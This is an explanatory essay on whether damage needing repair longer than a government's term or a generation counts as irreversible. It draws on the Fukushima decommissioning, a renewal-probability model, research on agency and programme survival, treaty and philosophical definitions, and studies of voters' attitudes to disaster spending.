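# When repair takes longer than a term of office or a generation: does the damage count as irreversible?

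## The question and its arithmetic

In ordinary speech, damage is irreversible when nothing can undo it. Much serious damage is not irreversible in this sense. Engineers, teachers or legislators may know roughly how to repair it, but the work would take forty years or a hundred, and the governments that would have to pay for it face an election every few years. Whoever begins the repair will have left office long before it ends, and many of those who suffered the loss will have died. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing such damage has to treat it either as final or as expensive to repair. Philosophers, scientists and treaty drafters define irreversibility in several ways. A very long repair raises a more specific difficulty, because the obstacle lies less in nature than in getting people and institutions to continue the work.

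### Forty years of work under four-year terms

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in north-eastern Japan. That December the Japanese government and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), adopted a roadmap for dismantling it. The work should end between 2041 and 2051, 30 to 40 years after it started, according to *Overview of progress on Decommissioning and Fukushima reconstruction* (2025) from Japan's industry ministry, METI. Members of Japan's lower house serve for four years, or less if the house is dissolved, according to the National Diet Library's *Information of Diet members*. A forty-year repair runs through at least ten general elections. An engineer who was 25 when the roadmap was adopted will be 65 in 2051.

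The 2051 target looks optimistic. The three reactors hold an estimated 880 tons of debris, which is melted fuel mixed with broken reactor parts, and two trial retrievals have so far brought out about 0.9 grams (Jiji Press, *15 Years On*, 2026). TEPCO once planned to begin full-scale removal at the No. 3 reactor in the early 2030s. It now expects to begin in fiscal 2037 at the earliest, and it has only just started considering in earnest how to clear the other two. Removing all the debris between 2037 and 2051 would mean taking out around 60 tons a year. Toyoshi Fuketa, who once headed Japan's nuclear regulator and now oversees the decommissioning at a state-backed corporation, told Jiji Press that he had thought 2051 difficult from the beginning. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant faces new delay in removing melted fuel debris*, reported that some experts expect the work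 to take more than a century, but TEPCO has kept the target.

*Restoration time* is the number of years needed to return a damaged system or capacity to its earlier level of function. *Capacity* here means the ability of people or an institution to do a task without outside help, including training successors. At Fukushima, the function to be restored is that of a stretch of coast where people can live and work safely, since nobody is trying to restore the power station. The official restoration time there is 30 to 40 years, while pessimists put it at over 100.

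The *electoral horizon* is the time until a government's next election, usually two to five years. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a body budgets and makes commitments. It need not match the term of office. For example, the cabinet that adopted the roadmap planned forty years ahead, although it had no assurance of staying in office for four. The *generational horizon*, set here at 25 to 30 years, is the time after which other people have replaced those who suffered the loss or those who hold the lost knowledge.

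Damage is *practically irreversible* if repair is possible in principle but there is no good reason to expect the people and institutions responsible to carry it through. This is a claim about expectations, so it needs a test. There are at least three candidates:

- **The electoral test:** restoration time exceeds the electoral horizon.
- **The generational test:** restoration time exceeds the generational horizon.
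- **The endurance test:** restoration time exceeds the period over which the repair effort can be expected to last.

The electoral test counts the damage at Fukushima as practically irreversible, but by the same standard any railway or reservoir that takes eight years to build would be practically impossible, and governments do finish railways. The test would be good only if voters and politicians refused to pay for anything due after the next election, and whether they do is a question of fact. The generational test has a better rationale, because after 30 years most of the people who remember the place and want it back are gone, as are most of those who first worked out how to repair it. Fukushima is practically irreversible by this test too, at least if the work runs past 2041. But the test relies on the assumption that a generation cannot hand a task on to the next, which is plainly false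 of some generations.

The endurance test sets no fixed number of years. Damage that takes fifteen years to repair may count as practically irreversible if the repair has weak sponsors, while damage that takes sixty years may not if the sponsors are strong. That seems right, but the whole difficulty then lies in estimating how long a repair effort will last.

### Repairs that need renewing and repairs that do not

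Restoration time alone is a poor guide to that, because some repair happens without anyone's help. Outside the plant, radiation in the air has fallen a great deal since 2011, which METI attributes to both decontamination work and the natural decay of the radioactive material. The number of evacuees in Fukushima Prefecture fell from 164,865 in May 2012 to 25,959 in May 2024, and the area under evacuation orders shrank from 1,150 square kilometres to 309. Some of that improvement would have happened whoever was in office, because radioactive decay proceeds at a fixed rate, but the melted fuel will stay where it is until someone removes it.

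*Natural recovery* is repair that proceeds by itself once the cause of the damage stops. *Active repair* needs money, staff or effort every year until it is finished. Many cases, like the land around Fukushima, involve both. Natural recovery still depends on politics to some extent, since someone has to stop the cause and later governments must not start it again. But it is much easier for a legislature to leave a ban alone than to vote for a budget forty times. Only active repair depends on repeated *renewal*, meaning a decision by a new government or legislature to continue a repair that an earlier one began.

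*The obligation to long-term governance* (Düvel and Schmidt, 2026), a paper by two philosophers on what democracies owe to people who cannot yet vote, distinguishes problems that a late burst of spending can fix from those that need continuous effort. In the paper's example, a country could let its roads and bridges decay and then spend a great deal in a short time to replace them, which would be wasteful and dangerous but would work. Other problems have physical, technical or social limits on how fast anyone can fix them, so later policymakers and civil servants have to share in the effort, and they can easily thwart it. The paper is about harm that will mostly arrive in 20 years or more, but its analysis of continuous effort also applies to the long repair of harm that has already occurred.

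The restoration time that matters is the shortest one achievable with full effort. A government that could finish a thirty-year programme in four years by spending more would face a large expense but would not need its successors' cooperation. TEPCO says it needs 12 to 15 years of preparation at a single reactor, partly to lower radiation enough to work there, which suggests that money alone would not shorten the Fukushima work to one term.

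### The chance of surviving every renewal

A repair that needs many renewals can be unlikely to survive even when each renewal is likely. Suppose each new government continues the repair with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that if one government stops the repair, it ends for good. The probability that the repair survives *n* renewals is then *p*ⁿ. With four-year terms, ten renewals take about forty years and twenty-five take about a century.

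| Probability of each renewal | 5 renewals | 10 renewals | 25 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Even if each new government is 90% likely to continue its predecessor's work, a repair that needs ten renewals will be finished only about one time in three. For an even chance of finishing, the probability of each renewal, *p*, has to be at least 0.93 over ten renewals and at least 0.97 over twenty-five.

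The same formula makes the endurance test more exact if we take an effort's expected life to be the time after which its chance of still running drops below one half. With four-year terms and *p* = 0.9, that time is about 26 years, between the sixth and seventh renewals. It is about eight years at 0.7 and well over a century at 0.98. The endurance test and the generational test therefore give much the same answer when *p* is near 0.9, but this is a coincidence, because a modest change in *p* moves the endurance limit by decades while the length of a generation is fixed.

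Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. One is that successive decisions are independent. *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results*, a study of American elections, found that when a party wins a district by chance, it is more likely than not to hold the seat a decade later. For the US Senate and the lower chambers of state legislatures, this is still true after three decades. If the party in power affects the odds of renewal, favourable and unfavourable decisions will each come in runs.

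Differences in support between repairs change how many survive. Suppose half of all long repairs have broad support and win each renewal with probability 0.98, while the other half are contested and win with probability 0.82. The average at the outset is 0.9, but 48% of repairs survive ten renewals, compared with 35% if every repair had a 0.9 chance each time, because most of the well-supported repairs get through. After five renewals, 71% of the surviving repairs are well-supported ones, so an old programme is more likely than a new one to win its next renewal, even if nothing about it has improved. Applying a single average *p* to every repair therefore underestimates the strong ones' chances of survival and overestimates the weak ones'.

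There is some support for assuming that an abandoned clean-up is abandoned for good. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models how politicians decide whether to keep a public agency. In the model, the disadvantages of closing an agency are that the closure is irreversible and that a replacement costs money. But a later government can revive a clean-up that an earlier one dropped, and how much repair remains then depends on what happened while work was stopped.

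### Work that stops and starts

Let the whole repair count as 1. In a working year the repair advances by *r*, and in an idle year it slips back by *d*. If work goes on in a share *a* of the years, the average speed is

*a·r* − (1 − *a*)·*d*

and the restoration time is 1 divided by that speed. Take a repair that would need 20 years of unbroken work, so that *r* is 1/20, and suppose idle years undo progress just as fast, so that *d* is 1/20 as well. With work in three years out of four, the average speed is 1/40 and the repair takes 40 years. With work in every second year the speed is zero, and the repair never ends. A quarter of the time lost doubles the restoration time, and half of it lost makes the damage permanent, though at no point has anyone decided to give up.

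If idle years do no harm, so that *d* is zero, working every second year stretches a 20-year repair to 40 years. If each idle year undoes a fifth of a year's work, the repair takes 50 years. A repair progresses only if *a*, the share of working years, is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). Below that share, the damage is practically irreversible, however patient the electorate is and however short the repair would have been without interruptions.

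Different parts of Fukushima have quite different values of *d*. Crews have emptied two of the four spent-fuel pools, and those pools stay empty. Contaminated water, however, keeps flowing. METI puts the flow at 70 cubic metres a day in fiscal 2024, down from 540 in May 2014, thanks to a wall of frozen soil and other measures. Even at the lower rate, a year without treatment would leave about 25,000 cubic metres of untreated water, and the wall needs refrigeration to stay frozen.

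The formula still underestimates the effect of interruptions, because it lets work resume at full speed as soon as a gap ends. In practice, skilled staff disperse and suppliers close during a gap, so a single ten-year break may set a repair back further than ten one-year breaks, although *a* is the same in both cases.

### How long public efforts last

Nobody has measured *p* for long repairs in general. The closest evidence is on the survival of public agencies and programmes, and most of it comes from the United States.

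*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) covers 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, with one observation per agency per year, 6,550 in all. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies had been terminated. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study. The 251 closures over 6,550 agency-years average about 3.8% a year. If that rate is constant, *p* is 0.86 per four-year term, and an agency has an even chance of lasting about 18 years and a 21% chance of lasting forty.

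Politics accounted for much of the variation. Lewis estimated how various conditions changed the hazard, which is the chance that a surviving agency would end in a given year. The hazard was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Such presidents governed in about 46% of the agency-years. Dividing the average rate on that basis, and ignoring the study's other variables, gives a *p* of roughly 0.89 under a friendly president and 0.82 under an unfriendly one. When one party controlled both the White House and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party later took both, Lewis calculated that the hazard rose by 236%. He appears to have added the separate effects; compounding them, as his model does, would give a larger rise. A change of majority in the House of Representatives had no clear effect without a change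 of president. Wars more than doubled the hazard.

These figures probably overstate how often the work stops. The study counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all change, even when much of its staff and purpose continues elsewhere. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and created the Surface Transportation Board to take over its remaining functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, which the same Congress closed, lost most of its functions, and only this kind of ending would clearly mean abandoning a repair effort.

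The estimate also depends on the sample. The older belief that agencies hardly ever die came largely from a 1976 study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, who found that only about 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. At that rate *p* is nearly 0.99, and the chance of lasting forty years is 88%. Lewis fairly objected that Kaufman's method missed every agency created after 1923 that died before 1973, and that it covered only executive departments, where agencies may be safer. But a repair that has already run for decades is more like Kaufman's survivors than like an agency founded last year, so the higher figure may be the better guide for it.

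A long repair depends more on the survival of a programme than of an agency, since an agency can outlive the task it was set up to do. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced the federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found that terminations and restructurings were common, and that budgets changed significantly even where programmes survived. A sitting Congress was most likely to kill, cut or transform a programme when its partisan make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that had enacted the programme. The budget changes matter more for the interruption formula than for *p*ⁿ, because a programme with half its money may continue to exist while the damage grows faster than the programme can repair it.

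Legal rules last much longer. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff summarises his research on more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900. Just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place a hundred years later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. If policies were lost at a steady rate, 80% remaining after a century would mean a *p* of about 0.99 per four-year term. Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to people no longer paying attention once the vote is over. He also found hints that policies that are easy to negotiate up or down, such as taxes, persist less.

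A rule stays in force when nobody pays attention to it, because repealing it requires action. But a repair funded by annual appropriations loses its money unless somebody votes for it each year, and each vote is a chance to settle on a smaller sum. The 0.99 figure therefore suits natural recovery under a standing ban much better than it suits active repair.

The founders of a long repair may try to gain some of that protection through a *commitment device*: a law, fund, treaty or independent body that makes the effort harder to abandon. A statute seems to help, since agencies with a statutory basis in Lewis's data were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. But Lewis doubted that creating an agency is much of a commitment in itself, because later governments closed so many of them. He suggested that detailed statutes, administrative procedures or budgetary arrangements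 might bind successors more effectively.

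## Where philosophers, scientists and treaties draw the line

In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles in which "irreversible" or "reversible" matters to the argument, and found that 74.7% defined neither word. Some writers use "irreversible" categorically, for events such as extinction that nothing can undo, while others use it relatively, for changes that could be undone but not within any period that matters to the people concerned.

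Damage that takes forty years to repair can be irreversible only in the relative sense, so it has to be measured against some standard. A useful standard cannot count every change as irreversible just because time runs one way, or assume unlimited time and money, since almost no change would then be irreversible.

### Cost, substitutes and the party who has to do the undoing

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system. It comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. Where a change falls on this scale depends on how long its effects last, what it would cost to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost.

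The land around Fukushima Daiichi scores badly on the first two variables, since the effects will last for decades and the clean-up is very expensive. According to Verbruggen, the third, substitutability, depends on how much weight people give to a thing's function and how much to its identity. A flat in another town is a substitute if the evacuees lost housing, but nothing can substitute for a particular village with particular neighbours, even if strangers settle on clean land there in 2051. The same weighting determines whether a skill has been lost when a machine does the work equally well.

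None of the scheme's three variables covers whether anyone will keep paying for a long repair. Revoking costs measure what it would take to undo the damage, so two clean-ups with the same total cost get the same score, even if one is funded all at once and the other needs its funding renewed ten times.

Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, define irreversibility relative to the party who would have to undo the change. A change is irreversible for a party X if it meets three conditions. First, its effects will probably last for X's lifetime or longer. Second, X neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them. Third, the change destroys something for which X has reason to think there is no substitute, or creates something without a functional equivalent, such as an unjust law or nuclear waste.

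Their test case comes from Tanzania, where the government granted foreign companies 99-year land leases to grow biofuel crops. In the coastal district of Kilwa, the Dutch company Bioshape persuaded villagers to give up about 34,500 hectares. It paid $12 a hectare for the whole 99 years, and the district government kept 60% of the money. When they negotiated, the villagers did not know that the land would pass to the central government at the end of the lease. Bioshape went bankrupt, but Tanzanian law had no procedure for returning the land.

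All three conditions hold for a farmer in Kilwa. The lease outlasts any adult's life, the farmer cannot legally end it, and $12 a hectare does not replace the hunting, firewood and medicinal plants the land provided. A village might outlive the lease, but it would not get the land back. The change may well be reversible for Tanzania as a nation, as Pols and Romijn accept, because nations usually last longer than 99 years and a parliament can change its land law.

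Pols and Romijn say that a new law may be irreversible for a citizen but not for the government, which is right, because the government can repeal it. But the definition gives an odd result when X is a government and the damage takes forty years to clean up. No cabinet can acquire the means to finish the work while in office, so if what was lost has no substitute, the damage is irreversible for each of ten successive governments yet reversible for the state they all serve. The electoral test also mistakenly treats each government as though it worked alone.

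If X is a voter, the second condition always holds, since nobody can clean up a reactor or a river basin alone. Whether the first condition holds depends on the voter's age. Damage that lasts forty years will outlast most people who are 60 when it happens, but few who are 20. The same damage is therefore irreversible for only some voters, although the electorate as a body will still exist when the repair ends.

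The two authors later moved closer to Verbruggen and treated reversibility as a matter of degree. They gave most weight to the point where a community can no longer reverse a change by itself, even if a national government or an international body still could. This seems better than the older definition, which does not distinguish a village that nobody will help from one that can expect help within a few years.

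In their 2013 paper, Pols and Romijn also propose a rule for doubtful cases: policymakers should evaluate a bad law as permanent unless it has an expiry date, even though a government might some day repeal it. Applied to long repairs, this rule would mean treating damage as permanent unless somebody had already arranged to end it. The strictness matters because they also adapt the Safe Minimum Standard, a principle economists devised for endangered species. Under their version, governments should reject any policy they expect to cause irreversible social harm, unless society finds the cost of rejecting it unacceptably high. Harm judged just short of irreversible would go through ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

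### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) distinguishes two concerns about irreversible harm. The first comes from economics and is about flexibility. If a decision cannot be undone and better information is on its way, it is worth paying something to keep the choice open. Economists call this sum the *option value*. The second comes from environmental ethics and is that some losses are different in kind from a loss of money.

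Sunstein takes his main illustration of option value from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined a government choosing whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting. To use invented figures, suppose developing the land is worth $100 million. As wilderness it is worth either $160 million or $20 million, with equal probability, and a study due in a few years will show which. The average is $90 million, so a government that had to decide today would develop. If it waits, it can keep the forest if the study gives the high figure and develop if it gives the low one. That yields $160 million or $100 million, an average of $130 million. Waiting is therefore worth $30 million more than developing now, and the government should wait unless the delay costs more than that.

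Now suppose that a later government could restore the forest for $20 million. If the land is developed at once and the study then gives the high figure, restoring the forest leaves a net value of $140 million. If the study gives the low figure, the land stays developed and is worth $100 million. Developing at once is therefore worth $120 million on average, and the advantage of waiting falls to $10 million.

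Suppose finally that restoration takes forty years and has to survive ten renewals. At 90% per renewal, its chance of completion is 35%, as calculated earlier. Assume also that the $20 million is spent whether or not the work is finished, and that land left half-restored goes back to development. The expected value of beginning the restoration, in millions of dollars, is

0.35 × 160 + 0.65 × 100 − 20 = 101

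which is barely more than the 100 from leaving the land developed. The advantage of waiting climbs back to $29.5 million, almost what it was when restoration was impossible. The example even flatters restoration, because it ignores the value of the forest during the forty years without one.

This is the best argument for treating very long repairs much like irreversible damage. It needs no threshold, because the extra amount worth spending to avoid the damage rises steadily as the chance of completing the repair falls. A government that reasoned this way could skip the question of whether the damage is irreversible, but it would need to estimate how likely its successors are to finish the repair, and such estimates are poor.

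The argument also has limits. Waiting helps only if the later decision is likely to be better. Both sides of a choice may also be irreversible. Money spent on pollution controls cannot be recovered, and Sunstein notes that cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. So a concern for flexibility can justify delaying a precaution as well as hurrying it. He adds that losing flexibility is sometimes an advantage, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. This applies to long repairs. Before the damage, a government has reason to keep its choices open, but once the repair has begun, the work is more likely to be finished if later governments find it hard to change course.

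Sunstein's other conception is based on what he calls incommensurability. People who mourn a lost species or a wild river do not think of it as a large sum of money, and an artificial watercourse would not replace the river for them even if it carried the same water. People do trade such things against other goods, so their value is not infinite, but incommensurability limits what a repair can achieve. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if something can be done about it but not enough. Replanted redwoods may provide shade and timber within a lifetime, but they will not be the ancient trees that were felled. For someone who valued those trees for themselves, the loss was complete when they were felled, and it makes little difference whether replanting takes ten years or eighty. A political threshold is therefore relevant only to losses that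 a successful repair would make good.

### Rules that name a period

Two treaties from the 1970s use almost the same phrase for lasting damage to the environment, but the phrase covers very different periods. The ENMOD Convention of 1976 bans the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, for instance to cause tsunamis or change the weather. An understanding drawn up alongside the treaty takes "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season, according to *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, a 2026 factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits methods of warfare likely to do "long-term" damage to the natural environment. Its background materials interpret this as decades.

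The difference makes some sense given what each treaty prohibits. ENMOD concerns deliberate attacks that use nature as the weapon, and a season is long enough to ruin a harvest. It also requires only that the effects be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Protocol I covers damage from any kind of warfare but requires all three conditions, so it prohibits far fewer acts.

Civilian rules set an even higher threshold. In its guidance on environmental impact assessment, Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency reserves "permanent" for effects lasting more than sixty years. That is fifteen four-year terms and at least two generations, so repair can take longer than either a term of office or a generation without the damage counting as permanent under the Irish guidance.

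The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines irreversibility by comparing the time natural recovery takes with a second period, instead of setting a fixed number of years. Glossary entries reprinted by Buhr and colleagues show that the second period has changed. In the fifth assessment report, a disturbed state was irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the disturbance itself had taken. In the sixth, it is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".

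The older wording classified disasters oddly because it compared recovery time with the time the damage took to occur. A meltdown takes days, so almost any recovery would take substantially longer and the damage would count as irreversible. Soil that farmers had exhausted over a century and that recovered in another century would count as reversible, although the people living there would wait far longer. The current wording avoids this problem, but users have to choose a timescale. Most serious environmental damage is irreversible on a timescale of four years, but much of it is reversible over a thousand.

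Climate researchers have sometimes made that choice openly. Buhr and colleagues cite two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political time horizon" of decades, up to a hundred years, from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The hundred-year limit presumably reflects what today's decisions can influence, since political decision-makers tend not to look that far ahead.

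In 2021 a panel of twelve lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, drafted a definition of ecocide, a proposed international crime of severe environmental destruction. The foundation published it in *Commentary and Core Text* (2021). The panel thought ENMOD's months were probably too short and Protocol I's decades potentially too long, and considered both "somewhat arbitrary". Its own definition sets no number of years. Damage is long-term if it is irreversible or if natural recovery cannot redress it within "a reasonable period of time". What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and prosecutors would not have to wait for the period to pass before bringing a case.

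Applied to damage that would take forty years to heal naturally, the rules give different answers. (The two treaties apply only to hostile acts, so their rows show only how they measure time.)

| Rule | Term | Meaning | Forty years of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENMOD understanding | long-lasting | months, or about a season | qualifies |
| Protocol I | long-term | decades | qualifies |
| Irish guidance | permanent | over sixty years | does not qualify |
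| IPCC, fifth report | irreversible | recovery much slower than the damage | depends on how fast the damage occurred |
| IPCC, sixth report | irreversible | recovery much longer than the timescale of interest | depends on the timescale chosen |
| Ecocide proposal | long-term | irreversible, or no natural recovery in a reasonable period | left to the court |

The ecocide panel was right that no particular number of years follows from the nature of damage. But if the drafters leave the number out, a judge has to choose it after the event. That is awkward in criminal law, where people should be able to tell in advance whether an act is a crime. A number written into the law may therefore be better, even if it is arbitrary and a judge would choose a more reasonable one.

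The IPCC and the ecocide panel also count only natural recovery. By that measure, the melted fuel at Fukushima would be irreversible damage even if a crew could remove it in a year. This restriction is harmless for ice sheets and defensible for a crime, since an offender should not get credit for somebody else's clean-up. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention has to consider active repair too. The formula in the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* is more suitable because it counts both natural recovery and active repair, though it leaves open whether anyone will attempt the repair.

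### Objections to a political threshold

None of these rules mentions elections or whether later governments will be willing to pay, and there are reasons to leave such things out. Calling damage "practically irreversible" makes a political forecast using a word that most people associate with physics. If a minister says a river is beyond repair when in fact parliament will not fund the work, voters who might have objected never learn that there was a choice.

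Whether this objection succeeds depends on who is using the word and when. A government deciding today whether to permit some damage cannot control the governments of the 2040s. It can only predict what they will do, and it would be careless to ignore a good prediction merely because it concerns people. Judge Stephen Breyer reasoned similarly in a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses. US law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before committing to it. Breyer argued that an agency that skips the study creates a risk of harm that may be irreparable, partly because officials are psychologically reluctant to tear down what they have built. They could physically demolish a half-finished project, but he thought it unlikely that they would.

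The objection is much stronger against a government that would have to carry out the repair itself. It cannot cite its own reluctance as evidence that repair is impossible, just as a debtor cannot refuse to pay because he knows he won't. So a forecast that the repair won't happen can legitimately inform a decision about whether to cause or prevent damage, but it doesn't excuse leaving existing damage alone.

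A political threshold also makes the same damage reversible in one country and irreversible in another. Two rivers might suffer identical spills and get different labels because a stable coalition supports cleaning up one and nobody supports cleaning up the other. This is not a defect if we accept a definition relative to a party. Doctors can cure an injury near a hospital that would be fatal far from one, and nobody concludes that "curable" is a confused idea. There is also a good argument for letting the label vary. Pols and Romijn point out that irreversible harm often reduces a community's ability to resist or recover from the next harm. Villagers who have lost their land have less with which to repair anything else, so a uniform standard would understate what further damage does to them.

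But the variation creates bad incentives. If companies had to take special care wherever damage was practically irreversible, they would have a reason to move their riskiest work to countries with a good record of cleaning up. This would in effect punish those countries for their reliability, and a government could win stricter protection by becoming known for abandoning repairs. A treaty probably needs one period for all its parties, even an arbitrary one. Within a single country the problem is smaller, and it helps to say each time for whom the damage is irreversible. "Irreversible for the villages of Kilwa" is more informative than "irreversible", and it leaves open that someone else could reverse the change.

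The most serious objection is that the label may discourage repair. Buhr and colleagues argue that classifying a change as irreversible can strongly influence whether managers and policymakers intervene at all. With the figures in the forest example, restoration is worth starting only if its chance of completion is above one in three. At 35%, starting would be barely worthwhile. If officials came to believe that the chance was 30%, they would not start, and the chance would drop to zero.

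How often this happens is unknown. The review by Buhr and colleagues examined how scientists use words and did not measure how officials respond to them. The effect could also go the other way. The review cites an analysis of arguments about climate engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), in which advocates used the threat of irreversible change as a reason for drastic action. Calling damage reversible has dangers too. Officials who exaggerate how easily an ecosystem can be repaired can use the promise of restoration to justify destroying it, and a developer who wants permission to drain a wetland has an incentive to call the damage reversible.

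One way to limit the harm of calling damage "irreversible" is to use the label only before the damage happens, when it can help deter people from causing it. Afterwards, it is more useful to state how long restoration would take and how likely it is to be completed, because even an unfinished repair can do a great deal of good, as the partial clean-up around Fukushima already has.

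## How far ahead voters and politicians look

The electoral test depends entirely on whether voters and politicians refuse to pay for anything due after the next election. Researchers have measured this best for disaster spending. A government can spend money on levees and emergency training before a disaster, or on compensation and rebuilding afterwards, and either way it later faces an election.

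### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They added up the relief and preparedness money that each of about 3,100 counties received in the three years before each election, then checked whether the president's party did better there than the county's voting history and the national swing would predict.

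Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. They estimated that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000, and they detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending. The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

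This was a bad bargain for the public. Healy and Malhotra also compared the damage in each county with earlier preparedness spending, and estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year cycle and about $15 over its useful life. The $15 estimate is imprecise, and their reported standard error is compatible with a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average over the projects the government funded, so if officials picked the most urgent ones, the next project would save less. But even $3 saved per $1 spent would be a good return.

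About half of the benefit of preparedness arrives within one presidential term, so voters' indifference to it can hardly come from an unwillingness to look past the next election. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic in the sense that they will not pay to prepare for disasters that have not happened yet. Their tests found no evidence that voters consider only the short term. Relief spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spending over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, for which the sitting president could easily have taken credit.

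The tests did not fully rule out one explanation, that voters reward payments to individuals but not spending on public goods. Only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes. Relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, did no better than preparedness spending. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters ignored preparedness spending because it came before the disaster or because it paid for public goods. The distinction may not matter much for long repairs. A clean river or a decontaminated coast is also a public good, so a government that restores one should not expect many votes for it, even if the work takes only three years.

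The New Orleans levees show what can happen to a long project under these conditions. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's flood defences, with completion due in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, ten presidential elections after Betsy. Healy and Malhotra think the push to finish it weakened as memories of the storm faded. Something similar may have happened after Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differ, and some of the repairs may have been finished by then, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

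One American programme suggests that governments may be able to win votes by preparing for disasters. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in the counties with a Project Impact grant than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. The Republican administration that followed cancelled the programme in February 2001.

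### How long gratitude lasts

A government that wins votes by helping people may want to know how long voters will remember the help. In August 2002, about a month before a federal election, the river Elbe caused the worst flood in modern German history. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government, led by the Social Democratic Party (SPD), sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund, which covered 78% of the direct damage. Bechtel and Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), compared the change in the SPD's vote in the 29 flooded districts with the change in the rest of the country. Before the flood, the SPD's vote had followed almost exactly the same trend in both groups, and it would plausibly have continued to do so if the flood had not happened.

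In 2002 the SPD gained about 7 percentage points in the flooded districts relative to the others. By the 2005 election, about 2 points of that gain remained, which is equivalent to halving roughly every eighteen months. By 2009 the remaining advantage was between 0.7 and 1.3 points, depending on the controls, and Bechtel and Hainmueller could no longer reliably distinguish it from zero.

They regard this as an upper limit, because the help was enormous, arrived just before polling day and obviously came from the government. On that basis, a cabinet that begins a forty-year repair might get some credit at the next election and a little at the one after. If all the benefits arrive in year forty, the governments in between have nothing to show voters, but they could earn credit of their own if the repair produced something visible in each term, such as a reopened village or a beach where people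 can swim again.

The Elbe study, however, measures how long voters remember a past benefit, while supporting a long repair requires willingness to wait for a future one. People may be better at waiting. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) cites evidence that people are less myopic about the future than about the past. The rapid decay of gratitude is therefore evidence about the incentives of whoever starts a repair, but weak evidence about whether the public wants it finished.

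### What people say when someone asks them

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. They also asked about a $2 million dam on a river that floods once every ten years. The dam would reduce the damage from a flood by about $20 million, so on average it would pay for itself in about a year, yet more than 30% of respondents opposed it or were indifferent.

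Bechtel and Mannino emphasise this reluctance. Gilens and colleagues read the same answers as support for prevention, and on the budget question they have the better case. Preparedness was getting only around 3% of what federal authorities spent on relief and preparedness combined. The public wants a share at or near 48%, so it is not keeping the government from spending more on preparedness.

Part of the remaining reluctance seems to come from not knowing what prevention can do. Some of Bechtel and Mannino's respondents first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave about $5 million more to preparedness than the control group, whose average was $44 million. Personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference, whether measured by respondents' own accounts or by records of damage in their counties. This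 casts doubt on the idea that people will support a long repair because they remember the damage, and so on the generational test, which partly relies on it.

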